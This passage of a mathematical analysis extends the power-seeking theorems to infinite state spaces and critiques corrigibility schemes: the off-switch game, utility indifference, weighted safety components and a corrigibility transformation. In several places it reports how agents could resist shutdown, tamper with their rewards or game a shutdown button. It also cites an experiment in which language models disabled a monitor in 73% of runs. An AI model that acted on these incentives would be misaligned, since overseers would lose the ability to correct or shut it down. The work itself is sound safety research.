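and a beats b under R∘φ. Each reward function that favours b has a different partner that favours a. This chain of inequalities does not need finitely many states, but most of what surrounds it in the theorems does.

### Infinite sets of options tie

Suppose the agent can move from s to any of n terminal states, and under D the rewards are independent and uniform on [0,1]. The agent picks the terminal state with the highest reward, so its POWER is the expected maximum of n uniform draws, n/(n+1). That is 0.5 for one state, 0.75 for three and 0.99 for 99. With infinitely many terminal states, the supremum of the rewards is 1 with probability 1, so the POWER is 1. An agent that can reach every terminal state on an infinite list therefore has the same POWER as one that can reach only every thousandth state on it.

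The strict part of Proposition 6.9 therefore fails. One infinite list of options can contain a copy of another, with infinitely many options left over, and still tie with it. In a finite MDP with continuously distributed rewards, two different occupancy measures almost surely have different values. In the infinite case, with independent continuous rewards, this still holds for any two fixed policies, but it can fail for suprema over infinitely many policies.

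Comparisons between finite and infinite sets still hold, and even become stronger. A single shutdown state has POWER 1/2, while the infinite list has POWER 1, and the probability that shutdown is better than every state on the list is 0.

Distance can also break the tie. If transitions are deterministic and s leads to at most m other states, the first reward the agent collects is at best the largest of m uniform draws, so

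POWER(s,γ) ≤ (1−γ) · m/(m+1) + γ,

which is less than 1. Consider a corridor in which the agent can, at every step, walk on or leave through an exit to a terminal state. At γ = 0.9 its POWER is at most 0.967. As γ tends to 1, the agent can afford to wait for an almost perfect exit, and POWER tends to 1. It does so too in a corridor with an exit only at every thousandth step. The ties thus return as γ approaches 1, where Theorem 6.13 applies.

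### Reward functions without an optimum

The rewards of the terminal states on the infinite list have supremum 1, but with probability 1 every one of them is below 1. Almost no reward function therefore has an optimal policy, so every action has probability 0 of being optimal, and both sides of the comparison in the second half of Proposition 6.9 are 0.

With finitely many actions, an optimal policy can fail to exist under average reward, as in the settling chain, but not under discounting. In the corridor, for any given exit, some later exit almost surely gives a higher reward, and walking on forever gives an average reward of only 1/2. Almost no reward function therefore has an average-optimal policy in the corridor, so Theorem 6.13 is vacuous there.

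The pairing argument still works because its inequalities hold for suprema as well as maxima. A version for infinite spaces should therefore compare the optimal values W_a and W_b rather than refer to the action an optimal policy takes.

### Counting in an infinite orbit

Let state 0 be shutdown, let 1, 2, 3, … be the other terminal states, and let R(n) = 1/(n+1), so that shutdown is optimal. If we keep only the states 0 to N, the orbit of R has (N+1)! elements, and shutdown is optimal for one in N+1 of them, so in this sense most reward functions make survival optimal.

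When we permute all the states, uncountably many permutations leave the highest reward on state 0 and uncountably many move it elsewhere. The two sets have the same cardinality, so "most", judged by cardinality, is true of both, and "at least half of the orbit" has no meaning. We also cannot pick a permutation uniformly at random, for the same reason that we cannot pick an integer that way.

The limit of the truncated problems can depend on how we truncate them. In this example, the limit gives the plausible answer that survival wins with a proportion of 1. But when both actions lead to infinite lists, different truncations give different answers. If we truncate the lists to equal lengths, each action wins half of the orbit. If we keep ten states behind a for each state behind b, then a wins 10/11 of it. The infinite problem does not determine which truncation to use.

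### Random rewards on a continuum

Rewards can be independent across states if the state space is countable, but not if it is a continuum. Suppose the states are the points of [0,1] and the rewards R(x) are independent and bounded, with mean 1/2 and the same positive variance. Computing POWER requires integrating over both the states and the random draw of R, so R must be jointly measurable in the two.

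For any interval I, the expected square of the integral of R(x) − 1/2 over I equals the integral of the covariance of R(x) and R(y) over all pairs (x, y) in I × I. Because the values of R are independent, this covariance is zero except on the diagonal x = y, which has zero area. With probability 1, the integral of R(x) − 1/2 is therefore 0 over every interval with rational endpoints, so R(x) = 1/2 at almost every x. This contradicts the positive variance. Joseph Doob identified this obstacle, and Kenneth Judd later examined it for economic models with a continuum of agents.

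Smooth random functions, such as Gaussian processes with continuous sample paths, avoid the problem by giving nearby states similar rewards. But an arbitrary permutation of the states can make a continuous reward function discontinuous or even non-measurable, so the function's orbit under all permutations includes functions outside the class D is defined on.

Only maps that preserve the correlations are left. Suppose two rooms occupy the intervals [0,1] and [2,3], and the correlation between two states' rewards depends on the distance between them. Exchanging each x in the left room with x+2 in the right one changes the distribution of rewards, because the points 0 and 3 are 3 apart while their images, 2 and 1, are 1 apart. The reflection x → 3−x preserves every distance, so it preserves the distribution. It helps with the theorem only if the dynamics of the two rooms are also mirror images.

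### Agents that never settle into a cycle

Turner and colleagues show that the long-run share of time spent in each state exists in a finite MDP, using the same ratios of polynomials in γ as the proof of Blackwell optimality. But if the states are the integers and the agent moves right forever, its share of time in each state tends to 0, so the limit is the zero vector, which is not a probability distribution. If every state has reward 1, the agent's average reward is 1, but the formula in Theorem 6.13 gives 0 because it multiplies long-run shares by rewards.

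On an infinite state space, POWER can also fail to have a limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that in finite MDPs POWER is Lipschitz continuous in γ up to γ = 1, so a strict POWER comparison at γ = 1 also holds for discount factors just below it. Their Lipschitz constant comes from a maximum over finitely many policies and states. The result fails in an infinite corridor without exits if D always picks the same reward function, which alternates between 0 and 1 in blocks, with step k! ending the k-th block. For suitable γ, almost all of the discounted weight falls within a single block, so POWER keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1 as γ approaches 1.

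Another lemma uses the number of states and the number of occupancy measures to bound how many times the set of optimal policies can change as γ varies. No such bound holds for the settling chain. A uniform recurrence condition, such as a fixed chance of a reset at every step, prevents the escape to infinity, but the theorem for general spaces must then include that condition as a hypothesis.

### A version with an invariant distribution

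The pairing argument works on any Borel space once a probability replaces the count. Let rewards be bounded and let γ < 1. Suppose there is a measurable involution φ of the state space with two properties:

1. For every policy that takes b, some policy that takes a has the mirrored occupancy measure, from the next step onwards.
2. D is invariant under φ, so R and R∘φ have the same distribution.

Then

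Pr(W_b > W_a) ≤ Pr(W_a > W_b).

By the chain of inequalities, R∘φ favours a whenever R favours b, so the probability that R favours b is at most the probability that R∘φ favours a. By invariance, the latter equals the probability that R favours a. Taking expectations in W_b(R) ≤ W_a(R∘φ) and using invariance again shows that the average optimal value for b is at most that for a. If φ also exchanges two states y and x, and maps every occupancy measure from y to one from x, then x has at least as much POWER as y.

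We still have to check that these events have probabilities. Let the reward function R_θ depend on a random parameter θ, with R_θ(s) jointly Borel measurable in θ and s, and let φ act on the parameters by a measurable map that preserves their distribution. If we treat θ as a fixed part of the state, the theorem for the discounted problem shows that the value is upper semianalytic jointly in θ and s. The event that b beats a is then universally measurable. The joint measurability assumption excludes rewards drawn independently at each point of a continuum.

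Suppose the terminal states form a circle of circumference 1, and the reward peaks at a uniformly random point and falls off with distance from it. After action b, the agent can reach any point on an arc of length 0.3, and after a, any point on the remaining 0.7. Some reflection of the circle maps b's arc into a's and leaves the reward distribution D unchanged, so a is favoured at least as often as b. The probability that a is favoured is exactly 0.7. The uniform distribution gives the two arcs different probabilities, whereas counting their points gives infinity for both.

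This result requires D to be invariant, whereas Turner and colleagues make a claim about the orbit of every D. For other distributions, a weaker result holds for pairs of distributions. If D makes b more likely to win than a, then the mirror image of D makes a more likely to win than b. We can't tell from this which of the two distributions describes the agents we will meet.

Exact copies are also rare outside highly regular environments. Suppose Pac-Man's ghosts move at random and their positions are part of the state. Walking into a ghost now leads to one known final state with certainty, but no policy that survives the next step can reach any particular final state with certainty. The options after survival therefore contain no exact copy of immediate death. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their similarity condition hard to satisfy.

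An approximate copy gives an approximate result. If the mirrored policy falls short by at most η in value, the same chain yields

Pr(W_b > W_a + 2η) ≤ Pr(W_a > W_b).

Requiring rewards to be smooth rules out most permutations, but it makes near-symmetries usable. If the dynamics are deterministic and the rewards have Lipschitz constant L, a copy whose path stays within h of the mirrored path has η ≤ Lh/(1−γ). For example, with L = 1, h = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, η is at most 0.01.

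### Retargetable decision rules

Turner and Tadepalli remove the MDP from the argument. They consider any rule that takes a parameter θ and returns the probability f(A | θ) that the outcome falls in a set A. The parameter may be a utility function or the reward settings of a training run. Permutations of d items act on θ, for instance by rearranging the rewards of d outcomes.

The rule is n-retargetable from A to B if, in each orbit, n permutations turn every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. The new parameters must all be permitted and distinct. Theorem 3.6 states that at least n times as many parameters in each orbit then favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, a ghost, an apple and a cherry have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and four of the six orders make survival optimal. The result also covers agents that minimise utility or choose at random with a bias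 towards higher utility, because it requires only that permuting the parameter redirects the choice.

An orbit under permutations of d items has at most d! elements, so the count is finite however large the state space is. The theorem also doesn't require an optimal policy to exist, because f may describe whatever a training process produces. Turner and Tadepalli point out that the theorem doesn't assume a finite environment, but did not see how to apply it to infinite-state POMDPs.

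One route is to permute features of the reward instead of states. In the analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, the reward at the end of an episode is a weighted count of four kinds of items. Suppose an algorithm can explore three rooms beyond the first, and the weights are positive and all different. If the trained agent stays in the first room, the key there must be worth more than the sword outside. Exchanging these two weights makes the trained agent leave to get the sword. The orbit of the weights has 24 elements, and the argument doesn't depend on the number of screens, so it would work equally well with a continuum of them. It does depend on what the algorithm can learn, because an algorithm that never finds its way out of the first room cannot be retargeted away from it.

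Without such features, we have to divide the outcomes into d cells ourselves, and "most" then depends on the division. Suppose an agent picks a final position in [0,1], positions below 0.1 count as shutdown, and the reward is constant on each cell and different between cells. With ten equal cells, nine lie outside shutdown, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for nine tenths of the reward functions in every orbit. If we instead cut the shutdown region into 90 cells and the rest into ten, the same theorem correctly implies that shutdown is optimal for nine tenths of every orbit. Requiring cells of equal length doesn't fix this, because the result would still depend on the coordinate, and rescaling it could stretch the first tenth of the interval over nine tenths of it.

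A division is meaningful when it matches something in the training process. Unlike the cells of an arbitrary grid, the four item weights are numbers that a designer sets and could have set differently.

### Whether the state description is a free choice

The same dependence underlies a long-running dispute about the finite theorems. Critics object that a single state, such as a game-over screen, could equally well be modelled as a million states that differ only in irrelevant details. Dying would then be optimal for most reward functions, because it would give the agent a million places to end up. On this view, the theorems' conclusions reflect a modelling decision.

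Defenders of the theorems answer that nobody is free to choose the states once an agent exists. Its designers have fixed what it observes and which actions it can take, and these, together with the environment's dynamics, determine the MDP. The claim that one game-over screen is really an astronomical number of states therefore depends on the encoding, and it is false for Pac-Man.

Critics reply that designers can choose different encodings, and that the choice affects whether survival offers more options than death. A crude encoding of Pac-Man could have three states: the start, death, and a single state for everything that happens after escaping the ghost. Survival then offers no more options than death. Defenders accept that different agents may have different encodings. They would form beliefs about which agents people will build, then apply the theorems to each.

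The disagreement is sharper in tree-shaped environments, such as the language task, where the same tokens are available after every text. If texts never end and rewards are independent and identically distributed across them, the future looks the same from every state, so every state has equal POWER. With two tokens and uniform rewards, POWER is about 0.67 for γ near 0 and about 0.82 for γ near 1. If a token can end the text, a finished text has POWER 1/2 and an unfinished one has more. Whether states differ in POWER therefore depends on whether the transcript is modeled as continuing after the user closes the window.

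Any environment with a constant set of actions becomes such a tree if we add a log of past actions to the state. The log affects nothing else, so critics find it absurd that adding it should remove the tendency to seek power. Defenders respond that reward functions on the enlarged state space can depend on the log, which makes it easy to reward any sequence of actions. Most such reward functions favour nothing in particular. If we instead carry over the original distribution of reward functions to the enlarged space, they all ignore the log, and the original tendencies return unchanged.

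Critics also suspect that realistic environments already contain a log, in camera footage or in the positions of atoms, since reversible physics preserves traces of the past. Defenders reply that a destroyed agent leaves no further traces, whereas the artificial log keeps recording the agent's choices.

In the version with an invariant distribution D, every probability in the theorem stays the same if we change the description of the states and carry D along with it. The conclusion changes only if we pick a new D that looks natural in the new description, such as independent rewards over the new states. The encoding is a fact about the agent, as the defenders say, but it does not give us a distribution over reward functions, and on an infinite space we cannot use counting instead.

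### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues against the theorems from their dependence on states. The paper replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network in which the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most reward functions favour going there. Either we accept this, in which case designers could defuse the threat by offering agents a Dreamland where they do no harm, or we say that a sophisticated agent would value all these states alike. Thorstad argues that if we say the latter, we give up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

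This is a good objection to reading "most" as a prediction, but it doesn't contradict the theorems. If D gives all of Dreamland's states the same reward but lets rewards vary elsewhere, exchanging Dreamland with the rest of the environment changes D, so the version of the theorem for invariant distributions does not apply. One can still expect agents that don't care for Dreamland to avoid shutdown, but the reason must come from D rather than from the number of states.

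Thorstad also argues that the theorems are too weak to support the conclusion that AI systems would disempower humanity. POWER is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent may want it to help people. An agent could also avoid shutdown without taking control. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Extending the theorems to infinite state spaces would not close this gap.

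His remaining objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. A person who helps an old lady across the street did not come close to having a robber's values, even if most rearrangements of that person's values would favour some crime. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this by noting that some elements of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

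We can put a number on how much asymmetry the argument tolerates. Suppose that no reward function favouring b is more than c times as likely as its mirror image. The proof of the invariant version then gives

Pr(W_b > W_a) ≤ c · Pr(W_a > W_b).

When c = 1, this is the invariant case. If training makes goals that favour shutdown up to 1,000 times as likely as their mirror images, and ties have probability 0, the theorem guarantees only that at least one agent in 1,001 prefers to stay on. The value of c depends on how training shapes an agent's goals, which none of the power-seeking theorems models.

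## Testing the theorems on corrigibility and shutdown

The theorems in this section concern specific designs for corrigible agents, whereas the power-seeking theorems concern how many reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues list five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should have no incentive to prevent the press or to cause it. Any agents it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise it should pursue its normal task.

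### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot considering an action whose value to a human, U, it does not know. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide. The human knows U and, being rational, allows the action exactly when U ≥ 0. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U,0)], while the better of the other two options is worth max(E[U],0).

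Since max(U,0) is always at least U and at least 0, deferring is never worse in expectation than either alternative. It is strictly better if positive and negative values of U both have nonzero probability. The argument works for any U with a finite mean, on any space. If U is standard normal, deferring has expected value 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and both alternatives have expected value 0.

The comparison can fail if U has no finite mean. Suppose U is −1 with probability 1/2, and otherwise 2^k with probability 2^(−k−1) for k = 1, 2, 3, …. Acting and deferring are then both worth +∞, so the robot has no reason to defer, although deferring would avoid a loss of 1 with probability 1/2. If U has a Cauchy distribution, E[U] is undefined, so the two options can't be compared. Taking the expectation of the difference between the options fixes both cases. Deferring instead of acting gains max(−U,0),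 which is never negative, so its expectation always exists (it is 1/2 in the first case).

Human error weakens the robot's incentive to defer on both finite and infinite spaces. If the robot is certain that U = 1 but the human allows the action only 73% of the time, deferring is worth 0.73 and acting is worth 1, so the robot acts instead of deferring. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses five statistics to characterise the robot's choice for arbitrary distributions of beliefs and human irrationality.

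A subtler problem arises if the robot can choose among infinitely many actions. Let action n = 2, 3, 4, … have value 1 with probability 1 − 1/n and −1 otherwise. Taking action n at once is worth 1 − 2/n, while deferring by proposing it first is worth 1 − 1/n. Deferring is better for every n, but both values have supremum 1 over n, so an ε-optimal robot may take any action n ≥ 2/ε without asking. With finitely many actions, a small enough ε would force it to defer. A theorem about near-optimal robots therefore needs a positive lower bound on the advantage of deferring.

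### Utility indifference

In the model of Soares and colleagues, an agent acts, learns whether someone has pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. The sets of actions and observations are finite. The agent receives a normal utility U_N if the button stays unpressed and a shutdown utility U_S otherwise. If the utility of shutting down is too low, the agent will give up some utility to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent will give up some to cause one. In the simplest case, they set the utility of shutting down to the maximum of U_N over all actions with the button unpressed.

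On an infinite set this maximum may not exist, and replacing it with the supremum changes the agent's incentives. Suppose the agent's nth possible first action earns 1 − 1/n if the button stays unpressed, and another action is certain to press the button. With a shutdown payoff of 1, pressing the button earns 1, and any action that doesn't guarantee a press earns less in expectation, so the agent strictly prefers to shut itself down. With any payoff below 1, the agent earns more if the button stays unpressed, provided n is large enough, so no constant payoff makes it indifferent.

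Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference instead lets the payoff depend on the first action a. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus the compensation

θ(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The expected utility of a then equals E[U_N | no press; a], however likely the press is. The choice of baseline matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that under a naive version, which gives the agent whatever utility it would expect once it has reached the button state, the agent may still gain by avoiding that state.

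Armstrong's formula carries over to Borel spaces if utilities are bounded and the probability of a press is strictly between 0 and 1 under every action. If an action makes a press certain, the first term conditions on no press, which has probability zero, so the term has no determined value.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates a gamble that illustrates the problem. An agent that normally makes 10 cars can gamble on making 20 or none, after building a small arm that presses the button if it loses. If the button stays unpressed, the agent must have won, so the formula for θ gives the gamble a value of 20 for every winning probability p > 0. This flaw already exists in the finite case. If the agent can choose p from a continuum, it can also bring the probability of shutdown as close to 1 as it wants without lowering the gamble's value. At p = 0 the designer has to set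 the value by convention, and setting it to 21 would make certain loss the best choice.

Conditioning causes more trouble if the shutdown signal is continuous. Suppose the signal includes the force x on the button, and the designer computes the compensation c(x) as a conditional expectation under the agent's default policy. If x has a density, each value has probability zero, so we can change c(0.7) to 1,000 and still have a correct conditional expectation. The change makes no difference under the default policy, but an agent that can set the force to exactly 0.7 receives 1,000. Sensor noise prevents this if it gives x a density under every action and the default policy can produce every range of forces that the agent can. Choosing a continuous c also helps, because c(0.7) then has to be close to its values at nearby forces.

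*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a utility-indifferent agent follows shutdown instructions. One condition is that the agent's prior has full support over the instructions. For a finite set, this means that every instruction has positive probability. On a continuum, at most countably many instructions can have positive probability, so full support guarantees positive probability only for open sets of instructions, not for each instruction. Instructions written as text form a countable set, so each of them can have positive probability.

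### An impossibility theorem for a single reward

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, argues that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a certain class of finite POMDPs. Each POMDP in the class has three special features:

- a shutdown action, after which the reward is 0 forever;
- a tampering action, which fixes all later rewards at a constant r̄, more than twice the largest genuine reward;
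- catastrophic states, which the reward function wrongly scores as positive.

The proof compares the optimal values of actions in the belief MDP. Shutting down has value 0, so an optimal agent continues whenever continuing has positive value. Tampering has value r̄/(1−γ), which is higher than that of any other action.

This use of a continuous belief space is sound. The actions are finite, the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, so the Bellman equation holds and an optimal stationary policy exists. The state must include whether the agent has tampered, because later rewards depend on it.

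The tampering argument doesn't need these existence results. Let M > 0 be the supremum of the genuine rewards. An agent that doesn't tamper now can get at most M + γr̄/(1−γ), even if it tampers at the next step. Compared with tampering now, it loses at least r̄ − M, which is more than M. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, so the argument holds for any Borel POMDP with bounded rewards. Wherever tampering is possible, an ε-optimal agent tampers immediately with probability at least 1 − ε/M. Discounting is necessary, because under average reward the agent loses nothing by waiting a thousand steps before tampering.

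The proof's last step has a gap unrelated to finiteness. It adds a state with reward r̄/2 that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe, and concludes that an optimal agent will go there. But tampering gives a reward of r̄, so the agent would tamper instead. The step is valid only in an environment without the tampering action. The theorem still holds because an agent that tampers has already abandoned its normal task.

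### Weighted safety components

Nayebi avoids the impossibility by giving the agent five separate utilities. In the one-step version, the agent sends a message and then either acts without approval, waits for approval, or switches itself off.

| Component | What it scores | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for approval | 1 or −1 |
| Switch access | Change in the expected availability of the off switch | −1 to 0 |
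| Truthfulness | Whether every message is true | 1 or −1 |
| Low impact | Change in the expected value of a set of auxiliary objectives | −1 to 0 |
| Task | Usefulness to the human | −B to B |

The agent maximises a weighted sum with decreasing weights α₁ > α₂ > … > α₅ > 0, subject to three further conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅, α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|,

where c is the nonzero impact score closest to zero. The theorem states that every optimal policy waits for approval, preserves the off switch, tells the truth and has no impact on the auxiliary objectives. Within those limits it does the task as well as possible.

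The proof has the agent wait instead of acting without approval, which raises its deference score by 2, a gain of 2α₁. The other components can cancel at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ of this, which is less than 2α₁ by the first condition. The argument for truthfulness is similar. Since both scores take only two values, the gap of 2 remains however many states, observations or messages there are. These two steps therefore carry over to Borel spaces, with integrals in place of sums over histories.

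The low-impact step does not carry over. Nayebi assumes that the impact score takes finitely many values, which guarantees a smallest nonzero impact, c. But the score is a difference between expectations under two beliefs, so with continuous observations its nonzero values can be arbitrarily close to zero. With B = α₅ = 1 and c = 0.01, the weight α₄ has to exceed 200, and if there is no smallest nonzero impact, no finite weight is enough. A later workshop version, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, measures impact against what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing at that step. One of its auxiliary objectives is a probability of shutdown, which can also vary continuously.

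A weaker statement holds without a smallest impact. If the agent can wait truthfully with zero impact, the expected size of the impact under any ε-optimal policy is at most

(2Bα₅ + ε)/α₄.

With α₄ = 200 and B = α₅ = 1, that is about 0.01. The theorem that allows for learning errors needs a similar change. It counts any nonzero impact as a failure, but a version for continuous spaces should count only impacts above a chosen size.

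The multi-step theorem has a more serious limitation, even on finite spaces. Correcting a mistake in one round can change all later rewards, so the proof requires each safety margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1−γ), where S = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The low-impact margin is below α₄. The ordering of the weights and the first condition make S greater than 4.5α₄. So 9γ/(1−γ) must be below 1, which means γ < 0.1. Nayebi gives a limit of up to 1/3 but overlooks that α₄ can't grow unless the larger weights grow with it.

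For larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. If clipping keeps every round's reward between −K and K, no margin can exceed 2K. The bound on later effects becomes 2Kγ/(1−γ), which is at least 2K once γ ≥ 1/2, so no margin can exceed it. The theorem therefore applies only to agents that give the future little weight. Its bound on the failure probability also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.09, the bound for five rounds multiplies the learning errors by about 17,000.

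### Safety first with infinitely many actions

Nayebi describes the weighted sum as lexicographic, meaning that the agent compares options by safety first and considers the task only to break ties. A weighted sum can reproduce this ranking if different safety scores always differ by at least some fixed amount. Suppose instead that action n = 1, 2, 3, … has safety 1 − 1/n, and task value 1 if n is odd and 0 if n is even.

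No action is safest, so a safety-first agent has no optimal action. A weighted sum of safety and task value doesn't always put safety first. Action 102 is safer than action 101 by about 0.000097. With a weight of 10,000 on safety, this difference is worth 0.97, less than the difference of 1 in task value, so the agent prefers action 101. For any weight w, the agent prefers action n to the safer action n + 1 for every odd n with n(n+1) > w.

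The task also never affects the safety-first ranking in this example, because no two actions are equally safe. Exact ties are generally rare when safety scores are continuous, so an agent that puts safety first may ignore its task almost completely.

Compactness can restore an optimum. If the action set is compact and both scores are upper semicontinuous, the safest actions form a compact set and the task score attains its maximum on that set. In a discounted problem with bounded rewards, we can discard every action that isn't optimal for safety and then maximise the task reward over the rest. This works for any finite number of components if every reward is upper semicontinuous in the action and the kernel is setwise continuous in the action.

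Even then, there may be no finite weight that reproduces the ranking. Suppose the agent chooses a in [0,1], with safety −a² and task value a. The safest action is 0, but with a weight w ≥ 1/2 on safety, the agent chooses 1/(2w), which is 0.00005 when w = 10,000.

If the options form a continuum, there may be no real-valued utility function that represents a safety-first ranking. Suppose options can combine any safety level in [0,1] with any task value in [0,1]. At each safety level, the function would have to give task value 1 a higher utility than task value 0, so some rational number would lie between the two utilities. The intervals between these utilities wouldn't overlap for different safety levels, so each level would need its own rational number. This is impossible because there are uncountably many safety levels but only countably many rationals.

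If a small loss of safety is acceptable, the weighted sum may still be good enough. When task values span a range of length D, any policy within ε of the best weighted sum has expected safety within (D + ε)/w of the supremum. With D = 1, w = 10,000 and a small ε, the loss is at most about 0.0001.

### Ways to restore the ranking

With a safety threshold, the agent maximises task value among actions with safety at least 0.99. In the example with numbered actions, it can choose any odd n ≥ 101. The agent has no reason to be safer than the threshold requires. The designer also has to know which thresholds are achievable, since a threshold of 1 would rule out every action.

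With a **tolerance**, the agent considers every action whose safety is within 0.01 of the supremum, so it always has something to choose from. But adding a much safer action can disqualify actions that were previously acceptable. Applying the tolerance to pairs of actions instead can create a cycle. If A, B and C have safety 0.990, 0.984 and 0.978 and task values 0, 1 and 2, then B beats A and C beats B on task value, but A beats C on safety because their safety differs by more than 0.01. In a discounted problem, keeping the total loss below η again requires a tolerance of (1−γ)η per step.

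Rounding the safety score down to a multiple of 0.01 makes 0.99 the highest level in the example, and every n ≥ 100 reaches it. Different levels differ by at least 0.01, so any weight above 100 enforces the ranking. However, the agent ignores safety differences within a level, and a tiny estimation error can move an action to another level. Rounding down preserves upper semicontinuity, so a safest action still exists on a compact set. Rounding up can destroy upper semicontinuity.

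The coarsest safety score has only two levels. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, start with finitely many options and give a bonus for complying with the human's shutdown instruction. The bonus must exceed the largest possible difference in task value and grow with the number of tasks. Because an infinite bonus would make all compliant options equally good, they rank options first by compliance and then by task value. This ranking also works with infinitely many options, even if task values are unbounded, provided that the agent knows which options comply. If option n complies with probability 1 − 1/n, ranking by expected compliance brings back the original problem.

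### Goals that accept updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives the agent a free choice between accepting and rejecting changes to its goal. Under the transformed goal, the agent considers only the reward for its current step. That reward is the long-run value of its ordinary action under the original goal, calculated as if the agent rejected updates, plus a fixed bonus δ if it accepts them. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that the agent performs as well as it would under the original goal as long as no update arrives. In an experiment with three language models, describing such a goal in the prompt reduced the rate at which they disabled a monitor from 73% to 1%.

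Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that it survives updates would never change the set of optimal actions. When the action set is infinite, a goal can meet this definition merely because no action is ever optimal, which leaves the set of optimal actions empty with or without the guarantee.

The bonus works on any action set. Accepting always scores δ more than rejecting with the same ordinary action, so an ε-optimal agent rejects with probability at most ε/δ. But the agent could also disable the channel that carries updates, and Hudson relies on this lowering its score. If there are infinitely many ways to disable the channel, which lower the score by 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, an ε-optimal agent may still use one that lowers it by less than ε. The guarantee therefore needs a positive lower bound on the reduction.

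Hudson's model isn't finite, because the agent's goal is part of the state and rewards can be any real numbers. The state can't contain every possible reward function on states, since there are more real-valued functions on any set than elements in it. Hudson instead suggests using a parametric family of reward functions or a fixed number of layers. A family with finitely many real parameters fits the Borel framework if the reward is jointly measurable in the parameters, states and actions.

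### Checking whether an agent stays corrigible

Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof constructs an agent that violates corrigibility exactly when a given computer program halts, and the construction needs unbounded memory. If the agent and its environment together have finitely many states, an algorithm can decide the question by searching the states they can reach.

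If Gaussian noise can carry the system into any region, almost every agent has some chance of a violation. So with continuous noise, it is often more useful to ask whether the probability of a violation is small enough than whether it is exactly zero.

Nayebi proposes a test that repeatedly simulates an agent for a limited number of steps. The agent passes if the estimated probability of a violation is below 1/4. An agent that commits a violation in 10% of runs would usually pass, although Nayebi's definition of safety requires a probability of zero. Simulation can support a weaker claim on any state space. If the simulator is accurate, 300 independent runs without a violation rule out a violation probability of 1% or more with 95% confidence.
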